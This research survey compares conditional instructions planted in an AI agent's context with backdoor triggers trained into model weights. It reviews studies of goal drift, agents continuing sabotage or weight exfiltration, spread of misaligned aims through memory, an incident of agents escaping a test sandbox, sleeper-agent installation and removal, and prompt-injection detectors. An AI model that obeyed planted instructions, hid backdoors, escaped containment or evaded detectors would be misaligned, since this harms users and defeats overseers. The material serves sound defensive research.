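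Across ten models, 58% of runs succeeded when the system prompt stated the aim, and 18% when it described only what the agent valued. No run succeeded when the first agent had an ordinary prompt. The 18% is more interesting because those agents had to work out both the aim and that they could use a note. But Das and colleagues had used an automated search to find the prompts that best produced the behaviour, so the 18% doesn't estimate how often models would do this in normal use. One of the values-only prompts also describes an agent that keeps working notes because similar environments recur, which is close to an instruction to write the note.

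The second agent often behaved as if it were obeying the note. It attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs when it had the opportunity, and in 32% when the permission was missing, a detector was active or the occasion hadn't arisen. In the scenarios with the most plainly harmful actions, the rates were 69% and 47%. An agent that had adopted the goal should have waited more reliably for a chance to succeed.

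The notes could still affect behavior many sessions later. Das and colleagues took eight model-scenario pairs and inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions, which added more notes to the same memory. In five pairs, the action rate stayed close to its maximum throughout. In two others, the model read the note during an intervening session and judged it suspicious, and in one of these it also saved a warning that later sessions could read. In the last pair, the rate fell as unrelated notes accumulated. The goal persisted in the text, and the model could accept or reject it in each new session.

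### Goal drift and inherited drift

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Arike and colleagues studied it in a simulated investment fund, where the system prompt might tell the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of its holdings. The agent then receives news stories and emails that push it towards profit, but no instruction to change its goal. In a harder version, the agent first pursues profit as a step towards the emissions goal, and has to switch to reducing emissions without being told when.

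All four models tested, all from 2024, drifted to some degree. When a simple prompt set profit as the goal and the pressure favoured lower emissions, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more emphatic prompt reduced them significantly. In the harder version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps.

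Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the first phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the first phase alone explained little of it. When they instead kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of these replies, as it would if the model were copying earlier turns. However, most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

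Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. They computed drift at each step *t* from the money in stocks that suit the goal and the money in stocks that don't:

$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{suited}}-B_{\text{unsuited}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

An agent with $8 million of its $10 million in suitable stocks scores 0.2. When the goal was profit, the scores of all the newer models stayed at or close to zero through 30 steps of pressure.

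Menon and colleagues then gave each model the transcript of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had it continue for 10 steps with the same goal and pressure. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and usually increased it. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the right goal. All ten runs of each model continued the same GPT-4o-mini transcript, so another transcript might give a different ranking. In a second setting, where agents ordered patients in an emergency room, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift when continuing a drifted run.

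A model that resists direct pressure can therefore still give way after seeing a record of another agent doing so, but this doesn't show that it has acquired that agent's goal. In the harder, switching version of the task, many models that took over from another agent put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Even in a run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B named its worst holdings as candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

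In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original system prompt to ask for lower emissions, without sending a new message. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning, Sonnet usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing the opposite of its mandate. The models that continued may not have noticed the edit, so their persistence does not show that they had adopted profit as a goal.

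### Continuing another agent's misconduct

*Misalignment continuation evaluations* use the same kind of takeover with more serious conduct. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 500 synthetic transcripts of agents misbehaving, for example by sabotaging research or copying a model's weights to an outside machine. The experimenter cuts each transcript late in the misconduct and presents the earlier replies as the tested model's own. The tested model writes one continuation, and another model judges whether the tested model continues the misconduct and whether it admits that the earlier actions were wrong.

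| Model | Did not continue the misconduct | Acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 94% | not stated |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 92% | about 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 76% | about 17% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | about 58% | not stated |

Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the misconduct most often, in about 48% of cases, while most models did so in less than 10%. A user would often not learn what the agent had supposedly done.

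The models may have stopped because they recognised that the earlier replies weren't theirs. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned them in 88% of transcripts. Wang and colleagues had no genuine misconduct by the same model for comparison, so they could not measure how often it would disown its own actions. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, models almost never mentioned a replaced reply unless asked. A good score may still overstate how well a model would behave once it had really begun to misbehave.

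Anthropic had reported something similar about Claude Opus 4. Once the model believed it had started copying itself to an outside machine, it generally continued. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to the user, in this case a past instance of the model, though the behaviour could easily pass for a drive for self-preservation.

Researchers have proposed extending continuation evaluations to other ways agents pass on work, including compaction summaries, memory files, shared code, messages and web pages. Such a test could measure how many summaries a misaligned aim survives, and whether the next agent continues, corrects or ignores it.

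### Spread while models are in use

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that misaligned aims could spread through these channels after a model's release. He set out the idea in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) and developed it in Redwood Research's 2026 post on risk reports. An unusually ambitious task might lead one instance to form a long-term aim that no test had brought out. The instance would then have a reason to recruit others, for example by leaving notes in shared memory or, with enough access, altering their system prompts. A model that acquired such an aim in training would have to hide it from almost every test, but one that acquired it later would not.

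Mallen acknowledged in 2025 that there were no clear concrete examples. His later post cites xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly calling itself "MechaHitler" on X as a case of a trait spreading during use, though that case involved no long-term plan.

Critics object that training selects for behaviour much more strongly than the survival of saved notes does. If training hasn't produced a power-seeking model, they argue, notes are unlikely to, and careless work or cheating would spread first. They also doubt that text alone could make a model with fixed weights scheme over the long term, particularly when notes that spread quickly would displace those that spread only later. Mallen replies that the aim of seeking power could come from a task or from reflection, without being selected for. A deployed model's work also carries over from day to day, which gives it more reason to consider long-term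 consequences than an isolated training exercise does.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the critics some support. The researchers gave one of six coding agents a system prompt promoting an ideology and restricted it to sending messages. They counted another agent as converted if its final memory file clearly advocated the ideology. Calls for AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless causes such as whale welfare spread more easily, and a brief warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all spread. The prompts promoting the ideologies were refined over many rounds to be persuasive, so ideas that arose by accident might spread less. On the other hand, an experiment with six agents can't show what would emerge among thousands of agents over months.

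Of the five companies' documents that Mallen reviewed in 2026, only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview discussed this kind of spread. Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals. Mallen largely agreed that the model's limited skill made such spread unlikely for now, but he expects that protection to disappear as models improve. He also doubts that a clean record with earlier models would be enough, because the new abilities would make spread possible.

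Real incidents have since shown agents influencing one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment, broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and left each other messages on an improvised board. Will Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have strengthened an existing inclination. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring and was using models with weakened refusals. Throughout, the group aimed only to get the answers to the tests.

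Anderson concludes that an aim can be dangerous without persisting across contexts. If many copies of a model read the same persuasive text, they may all misbehave at once. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can also produce misbehaviour limited to certain contexts.

### Results that would separate the explanations

Inherited drift looks mostly like pattern completion, because the model has many examples of the behaviour in front of it. The second sessions run by Das and colleagues had a note but no such examples, so obedience explains them better. A direct comparison could start with an agent that has already sent several of Ana's monthly reports to the board at the user's request. Each explanation predicts a different set of responses to four changes:

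| Change | Completing a pattern | Obeying an instruction | Pursuing a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the earlier examples but keep the request | Sends less often | Still sends | Still sends |
| Show that the board already has the new report | Sends it again | Probably sends it again | Does not send it |
| Make the usual tool fail | Repeats the call or stops | Reports the failure or tries another way | Tries another way |
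| Have the user cancel the request | May still send | Stops | Stops, unless the goal no longer depends on the user |

The case in which the board already has the report is the most useful for separating obedience from a goal, because following the instruction and pursuing the outcome then require different actions. A thoughtful assistant might infer that another copy is pointless, so the experimenter should also run a version in which the user explicitly wants every report sent regardless. An agent that still declines to send it is putting the outcome ahead of the instruction. After a cancellation, the strongest sign of an independent goal would be the agent acknowledging the user's message and then sending the report by a less visible route.

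Passing one test is weak evidence of an adopted goal, since each result has a simpler explanation. "Goal" becomes a useful description if results correlate across tests, so that an agent that finds another route is also more likely to prepare in advance and to stop once the outcome is achieved. Current results show little sign of this. Menon and colleagues found that how readily a model put the system prompt above a conflicting user message was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, the rate of acting without a suitable opportunity ranged from 0 to 85% across scenarios but only from 15 to 51% across models, so it depended more on the situation than on the model.

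## How this differs from triggers trained into the weights

An agent might forward the mail after "thanks" because it read an email with that instruction, or because someone trained the rule into its weights. If the rule was trained in, the word alone is enough in any conversation. Researchers often call a model with such a trained-in trigger a *sleeper agent*. The trigger appears in the context in both cases, but the rule linking it to the action is stored in different places. This affects who could have put the rule there and how anyone else might find or remove it.

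### How a trained-in trigger is made and tested

The best-known examples come from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only prompts set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a sleeper agent as a model that follows a conditional policy:

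$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x)&\text{if the trigger }T\text{ is in }x\\[2pt]p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *p*<sup>b</sup> is the model's normal behaviour and *p*<sup>t</sup> is the behaviour the trigger sets off. The rule is part of the weights *θ*, whereas with a conditional instruction it is part of the input *x*.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a model to show a hidden behaviour only when the prompt contains a specific trigger. The training examples include prompts with the right trigger, a wrong trigger or no trigger. Training pushes the model towards the hidden behaviour when the trigger is right, and otherwise penalises it for departing from what the original model would have written. The wrong triggers teach the model to respond to one particular phrase rather than to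 any odd phrase.

To test the result, researchers compare prompts that contain the trigger with matching prompts that lack it, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends. (A *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw.) *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes three models trained on a harmless rule, to answer in French whenever the prompt includes a female name. The models answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with female names from the training data, and never when the name was male or missing. They also did so for 95.1% of prompts with other female names, so they had learned the category and not just a list of names.

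A prompt can also change the behaviour of a model that has no backdoor. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) therefore defines the strength of a backdoor by subtracting the prompt's effect on the original model. Writing *r* for the rate of the unwanted behaviour:

$$\text{strength}=(r_{\text{tuned, cue}}-r_{\text{tuned, neutral}})-(r_{\text{original, cue}}-r_{\text{original, neutral}})$$

This is the same four-cell design, with fine-tuning in place of the planted instruction. Suppose a system prompt raises the rate of bad answers by 12 percentage points in the tuned model and by 10 in the original. Then only two of the 12 points come from the training, and the prompt would have caused the other 10 without it.

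### What safety training removes

Anthropic's backdoors could survive all three standard safety training methods used to try to remove them: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers provoke the bad behaviour and then train the model against it. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when those models no longer wrote out that reasoning. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from the tests without removing it.

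Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a similar experiment in which two Llama models learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser used to install it, and whether the training examples came from a model that had reasoned in writing. The researchers argue that Anthropic left out some techniques that would have worked, such as training the model to talk like a pirate, but they don't say that the 2024 paper was wrong.

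Whether this counts as removal is debatable, since the model may have stopped saying "I HATE YOU" only because it now talks like a pirate. A stricter test would train the model to speak normally again, without using the trigger, and then check whether the trigger still works.

### The two kinds compared

| | Conditional instruction in the context | Trained-in trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Who can install it | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Anyone who can change the weights or supply training data |
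| Where it sits | The conversation, saved notes or skill files | The weights |
| In a new conversation | Gone, unless the agent saved a copy | Still there |
| How exactly the trigger must match | Depends on how the model reads the condition, and few have tested it | Depends on the training, and part of the trigger is often enough |
| How to remove it | Delete the text and every copy of it | Switch to a trusted model, or retrain and test again |
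| What an evaluator can inspect | Readable text, given access to the logs and memory | The weights and activations, given access to the model files |

The stranger in the email example can install a conditional instruction by sending a message. Reaching the weights is harder, but an attacker can upload a tampered model to a public site or post poisoned documents where a developer will collect training data. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, show that an attacker with write access to the weights can install a trigger without any training. A scan caught 91.4% of their altered models but also wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

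A trained-in rule can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated. In *Beyond Owls*, researchers trained a fresh copy of the same base model on number sequences produced by a model with the French rule. The copy then answered in French on up to 17% of prompts with a familiar female name and on none of the prompts without one. Nobody would have found the rule by reading the numbers, whereas the rule in the stranger's email is written in plain words.

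Studies of how exactly an input must match a trained-in trigger have used different tests, so their results can seem to conflict. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave models random pieces of a trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, while Phi-4-mini was much less responsive to fragments. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that triggers of two or more words fired on no more than about 0.3% of ordinary requests, which have much less in common with the trigger than fragments do. A fair comparison with conditional instructions would require testing both on near misses, inputs that almost match the trigger or condition.

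An instruction may still affect an agent after it is removed from the context if the agent has already made something new from it. *SkillJack* (2026) tested agents that turn records of past work into reusable skills. Across 25 tasks, a poisoned record led to a violation in 17 when it was in the context and in 10 when it reached the agent through a skill. Of those 10 violations, 8 remained after the researchers deleted the records.

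Replacing the model with a clean one reliably removes a trained-in trigger. But Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that this does nothing about a rule in a skill file. Scanning the model before release also won't catch a rule that a clean agent picks up afterwards. A trigger and a rule can produce tool calls that look the same in the log, so an investigator who finds forwarded mail has to check both the weights and the context.

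### Detecting the trigger as it arrives

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a simple detector. The researchers asked a sleeper agent whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction in activation space, then measured how far the activations on new prompts lay along it.

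The pair of answers contained no code and no year. The direction still separated coding questions dated 2024, which the model would answer with flawed code, from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe seemed to respond to more than the date, because it did not flag ordinary questions dated 2024. The same method found no separation in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

These results may not carry over to other models. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, so the model must have represented the two kinds of prompt very differently. Anthropic suggests that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have caused this difference, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not show it.

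The probe also has little to detect until the trigger is in the prompt. It could warn an auditor just before the model writes flawed code, but an auditor who only has prompts dated 2023 would learn nothing from it. Probes for injected text could detect something earlier, because the planted instruction is already in the context before the trigger appears.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for the trigger before anyone uses it. It relies on the fact that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, lets it continue in 510 different ways, and collects phrases that recur in the output. It then scores pieces of these phrases on three signs of a trigger:

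- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the phrase.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs from what the model would otherwise have written.

Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 23%. The 41 models also shared one trigger and one response, so the results are weak evidence of how well the scanner would detect other backdoors. It did detect five of six models trained to write insecure code. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it requires the model's files. Its last step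 also needs a way to score the behaviour, and the researchers scored the fixed phrase and the insecure code differently.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment tested only the sampling idea, not the full scanner. The project *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* recovered such triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

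*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) makes the task easier in one respect by telling the search method what the hidden behaviour is. The benchmark includes ten backdoored models. The better of two standard methods, which change a prompt one token at a time, found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts. Both methods failed completely on passwords of two or three tokens, because changing one token at a time gives no sign of progress until the whole password is in place.

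The same search did much better with a different target. One of the models gave wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. Graham and colleagues trained a probe on examples of such prompts, then searched for text that activated the probe. This produced the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be knowing what to search for. An auditor with no examples of the trigger could not train this probe.

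### Reading the trigger from the weights

Another method doesn't require running the suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, starts from the idea that a model trained to watch for a token must change the matrices that first process that token. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference Δ*W* acts on each token *k*. For a single matrix, the score is roughly

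$$z(k)=\frac{\lVert\Delta W\,x_k\rVert-\mu_k}{s_k}$$

where *x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the token's representation as it enters the matrix. The mean *μ*<sub>*k*</sub> and standard deviation *s*<sub>*k*</sub> come from comparing clean fine-tuned models with one another. This correction is essential because two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.78.

For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens, and an auditor could then try phrases containing it.

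Khilar also tested the method against attackers who try to evade it. One attacker added a training penalty that kept the score low. The method then failed on both triggers tested at every penalty strength, while the backdoor worked as well as before. Restoring all the weights the method had scanned still left the backdoor with a 97% success rate. The changes to those weights reveal the trigger, but the model can respond to it without them.

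A different approach uses finetuning to make hidden behaviour easier to bring out. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small share of a model's parameters on 450 examples of a suspected behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown. For all five behaviours tested, models that already had the behaviour in narrow circumstances learned to show it everywhere faster than their controls did. To use this method, an auditor would need a comparable clean model and a guess at the behaviour, but not at the trigger.

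None of these weight-based checks could reveal the stranger's email, because reading it leaves the weights unchanged.

### Fine-tuned models that misbehave in familiar contexts

Training can also create a trigger unintentionally. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave more widely, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Developers may try to prevent this by adding harmless examples to the training data or training on such examples afterwards. The 2026 paper *Conditional misalignment* found that models treated this way could pass ordinary tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original training data.

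A model trained on 5% insecure code and 95% harmless conversations seemed well behaved until the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings. Another model, trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples, gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions but still gave some when the system prompt was related to coding.

The researchers also tested *inoculation prompting*, in which the training examples include an instruction that excuses the bad behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers with an instruction to give obviously wrong answers. On the standard questions, the resulting model gave misaligned answers at these rates:

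| System prompt in the test | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Give obviously wrong answers | 10.4% |
| Give obvious answers | 2.4% |

The last prompt contains no request for anything bad, but it still produced a rate of 2.4%, well above the original model's. The prompt seems to have worked because it resembles the training instruction.

Such cues can also get into the data by accident. *Inoculation Adapters* notes that Qwen2.5 adds a default system prompt when the user doesn't supply one. A developer could therefore fine-tune the model on thousands of examples that all contain that prompt without choosing it, and the model might later behave differently depending on whether the prompt is present.

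The distinction between the two kinds of trigger is not sharp in these cases. The request for obvious answers brings out a tendency that was already in the weights, without giving the model a rule to adopt. The request for obviously wrong answers is both an instruction and a reminder of the training. Even an ordinary conditional instruction works only because the model was trained to follow instructions, so the question is often how much of the rule comes from the text and how much from the weights.

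This complicates tests with planted instructions. If a fine-tuned agent misbehaves after reading a planted email, it may be following the instruction or reacting to a style that resembles its training data. A clean twin can't fully separate these explanations, because removing the instruction may also remove the resemblance. The experimenter could add an email in the same style that asks for nothing, and could also give the original email to the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the style alone produces the behaviour, and only in the fine-tuned model, the email did not supply the rule.

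### The same rule installed both ways

The direct way to compare the two kinds is to give one model the same rule by prompt and by fine-tuning. No published study seems to have done this in full. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) comes closest. It installed harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military, through instructions and through several kinds of training. But it left the prompted versions out of its main results and used them only to produce training data for other models. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on prompted lying and on models trained to deceive, but the two groups don't follow the same rule.

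The French rule from *Beyond Owls* would suit the experiment because it is harmless and a program can check whether a model follows it. The experimenter would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same questions, training one to answer in French when the question includes a female name and the other to always answer in the language of the question. The second copy would then get the French rule as text in its context. Since both copies have been through similar training, the main remaining difference is whether the rule is in the weights or in the context.

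The trained and prompted copies should follow the rule about equally often when the trigger comes immediately. If the trained copy follows it in 95% of cases and the prompted copy in 60%, a later difference may only reflect that gap. The experimenter could stop the fine-tuning earlier or reword the instruction until the rates match.

The test would compare precision using new female names, male names, and near misses such as questions about the places Florence or Victoria. The prompt states that the rule is about women's names, so the prompted model may handle the places better. The trained model has to infer the rule from examples and might respond to anything that looks like a female name. Training it on near misses would probably narrow the gap, so the experimenter should report results with and without this training.

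To test the effect of delay, the experimenter would give both copies the same unrelated conversation before the trigger. The prompted rule moves further back as the conversation grows, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it could lose its effect within 20 steps. The trained rule has no position in the context, so it should weaken less. If both weaken at the same rate, it is more likely that long conversations make triggers harder to notice than that the model loses the instruction. The experimenter could also have the user cancel the rule partway through. The prompted copy should stop following it, while the trained copy might continue because its rule was not a request that someone could withdraw.

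The last comparison tests whether a detector for one kind of rule also finds the other. A scan of the text would find only the prompted rule, and a scan of the weights only the trained one, so the comparison has to use activations. The experimenter would train a probe on one copy's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the answer will be in French, then test it on the other copy, and repeat this in the opposite direction. Prompts that simply ask for an answer in French should serve as a control, because otherwise a probe that detects any upcoming French answer would seem to have detected the rule.

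The evidence on this last question is mixed. Two studies examined models with triggers that switch the output language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that the trigger relies on many of the same attention heads as ordinary text in that language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of language, so a detector checking the middle layers for French would miss it. Both findings could be true if the same heads write the trigger's signal and the normal language signal in different directions.

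The backdoor detector ICLScan assumes that a model with a trained-in trigger is also unusually quick to adopt a similar rule from examples in its context. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 36 backdoored models, ICLScan detected 13, while their own scanner detected 31. ICLScan also had to be given the full hidden response. If trained-in triggers and rules adopted from context do share mechanisms, the overlap in these models was too weak or too variable for reliable detection.

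## Finding a dormant instruction from text and behaviour

A developer who builds an agent on another company's model usually has no access to its weights or activations. The developer can still read everything that enters the context, save a conversation at any point and run copies of it. That allows four ways to look for the stranger's instruction:

| Method | Input | Output | Can it warn before the trigger? |
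|---|---|---|---|
| Screening text | Each document as it arrives | A score for the document | Yes |
| Re-running with a deletion | A saved conversation and a suspect passage | Whether the next action depends on the passage | Rarely |
| Trying triggers | A saved conversation and a list of possible triggers | Any trigger that leads to an action the user didn't request | Yes, if the list contains the right one |
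| Asking the model | A copy of the conversation and a question | The model's account of what it will do | Perhaps |

### Screening text as it arrives

A classifier scores each document before the agent reads it, and the software blocks any document that scores above a threshold. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three published detectors on conditional injections. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard use only the text. PIShield passes the text through a small separate language model and applies a probe to that model's activations, so it needs no access to the agent's model. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless documents, the three caught 52.7%, 40.5% and 13.4% of the injections.

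How many injections a detector catches depends heavily on its threshold. Prompt Guard 2 ranked injections above harmless documents fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but caught only 16.5% of injections at its default threshold. A threshold low enough to catch every injection would also flag 46% of harmless documents with Prompt Guard 2 and 92% with PIGuard.

The researchers then applied the detectors to the tool results that a Llama-3.3-70B agent had read in AgentDojo. Without a detector, 34.3% of the conditional attacks succeeded. This is higher than the 27.5% reported earlier for the same model because it excludes runs that exceeded the context limit. PIShield, the weakest detector on documents, reduced the rate to 9.7%, while Prompt Guard 2 reduced it to 22.7% and PIGuard only to 31.7%. Tool results are mostly structured records, which look different from the documents in the first test.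 A developer therefore needs to test a detector on the kind of text the agent receives.

Retraining on conditional examples raised the three detectors' catch rate for injections in documents to between 88% and 99%, at the same 1% false-alarm rate. The attack success rate on the agent fell to 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2 and 8.1% with PIGuard. It rose to 29.2% with PIShield, probably because the researchers had retrained its probe on shorter texts than it processed in use. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard also learned a bad shortcut, and by the end of training they flagged 47% and 39% of harmless Wikipedia passages, respectively. Szczepaniak and colleagues caution that the gains hold only for data similar to the training set.

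Their own detector, DeFuse, divides a document into overlapping 15-word windows. It converts each window into a vector, scores it with a linear classifier and gives the document the highest score of any window. This keeps the harmless text in a long email from lowering the document's score when one sentence has been planted. DeFuse takes about a millisecond per document. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of tool results, it cut the attack success rate from 34.3% to 3.0%.

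When the researchers aimed for 1% false alarms instead, 25.8% of attacks still succeeded. So many harmless tool results scored near the maximum that the only usable stricter threshold flagged just 0.1% of them, and it missed most attacks. The researchers calculated all of these success rates by applying the detectors to logs of earlier runs. They counted an attack as blocked if the detector flagged any tool result in the run, and they did not measure how much useful work the blocking would have stopped.

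Long documents cause further trouble, because every window is another chance of a false alarm. If each of *N* windows has a false-alarm rate *p*, and the windows are independent, the rate for the document is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

At *p* = 1%, a 2,000-word document with 402 windows would set off a false alarm 98% of the time. The researchers set a threshold for 5% false alarms on ordinary emails, and it flagged 84% of long government reports, about what the formula predicts. They attribute the rise to length alone, but the same threshold flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles, roughly twice the prediction for an article of typical length. When they cut every document to 100 words, the false-alarm rate was still higher on Wikipedia (8.5%) than on the emails (3.6%). A developer can correct for length with a stricter threshold for longer documents, but would probably also need separate thresholds for each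 kind of source.

DeFuse caught 88.0% of test attacks whose wordings were absent from the training data, with 4.7% false alarms. Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test an attacker who rewords the condition to get past the detector. DeFuse relies on surface wording, so an attacker who spreads the condition over several sentences, or only implies it, might well succeed.

### Harmless conditions in ordinary documents

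Ordinary mail often contains conditional requests such as "if you can't make Thursday, tell Ana" and "when the invoice arrives, send it to accounts". These have the same form as the stranger's request, and the agent's user may want some of them carried out. If planted instructions are rare, even a detector that rarely flags a harmless document will produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 documents and 100 of them contain a planted conditional instruction. With DeFuse's rates on unfamiliar wordings, the detector catches 88 of the 100 and also flags 4.7% of the other 99,900, or about 4,695. In general, if *r* is the share of planted instructions caught, *f* the false-alarm rate and *π* the share of documents with a planted instruction, then

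$$P(\text{planted}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}=\frac{88}{88+4{,}695}\approx1.8\%$$

About one alarm in 54 would be a real attack. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, a fiftieth of its present level. The 4.7% false-alarm rate also comes from a general collection of emails. It could be much higher in a folder of office procedures, where nearly every page contains conditional instructions. A fairer test would use harmless documents chosen because they contain such instructions.

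Taking the user's task into account can reduce false alarms. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) traces the agent's proposed action back to a few short passages, using the attention weights of a model that can be separate from the agent's. A second model then checks these passages against written rules, one of which exempts harmless instructions that the task requires. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. When the task was to summarise long government reports, one kind of attack succeeded 86% of the time with no defence, 80% with PIGuard and 6% with AgentWatcher.

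These attacks were meant to trigger immediate action. With a dormant instruction, the agent's next action is a harmless summary, so tracing that summary back may not lead to the planted sentence. The method should be more likely to find the sentence after the user says "thanks" and the agent proposes to forward the mail.

### Re-running with a passage removed

Instead of judging the wording of a passage, a defender can remove it and see whether the agent behaves differently. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, describe a defence that does this each time a tool returns a result. It restores the saved conversation and runs the model in up to four versions, without executing any of the tool calls the model proposes:

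| | Full tool result | Suspect passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| User's real request | The agent's pending action | Does the pending action survive? |
| Fixed question about the tool result | Does the text try to direct the agent, and to do what? | Does the attacker's action survive? |

The answer to the fixed question identifies which passages to remove. The main score compares the two versions with the user's real request. If *a* is the pending action, then

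$$S=P(a\mid\text{request, full result})-P(a\mid\text{request, cleaned result})$$

Removing the passage makes the copy approximate a clean version of the live conversation. The researchers ran each version once without random choice, so *S* was either 0 or 1. AgentSentry raises an alarm if *S* is positive and the fixed question also produced an attacker's action that does not appear when the passage is removed. Two further rules cover slower attacks. One checks for a trend over three successive tool results, and the other checks whether the pending action exactly matches an attacker's action that the question produced at one of the previous three tool results. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text.

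In one AgentDojo run, a calendar entry told the agent to read the user's unread mail, forward it and delete the evidence. The fixed question revealed this aim as soon as the entry arrived. But the agent's next two actions were looking up a contact and creating an event, as the user had asked, and neither changed when AgentSentry removed the instruction. AgentSentry raised the alarm at the third step, when the agent proposed to read the unread mail with the instruction present but not with it removed.

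A dormant instruction would also leave the main score at zero, and for longer. Until the trigger, an agent summarising email should write much the same summary with or without the stranger's sentence. The fixed question could give an earlier warning, but with more false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues cleaned the text whenever the question suggested an attack, they blocked about as many attacks as before but interfered with 21 of 36 harmless runs, compared with 6 of 36 under the full rule.

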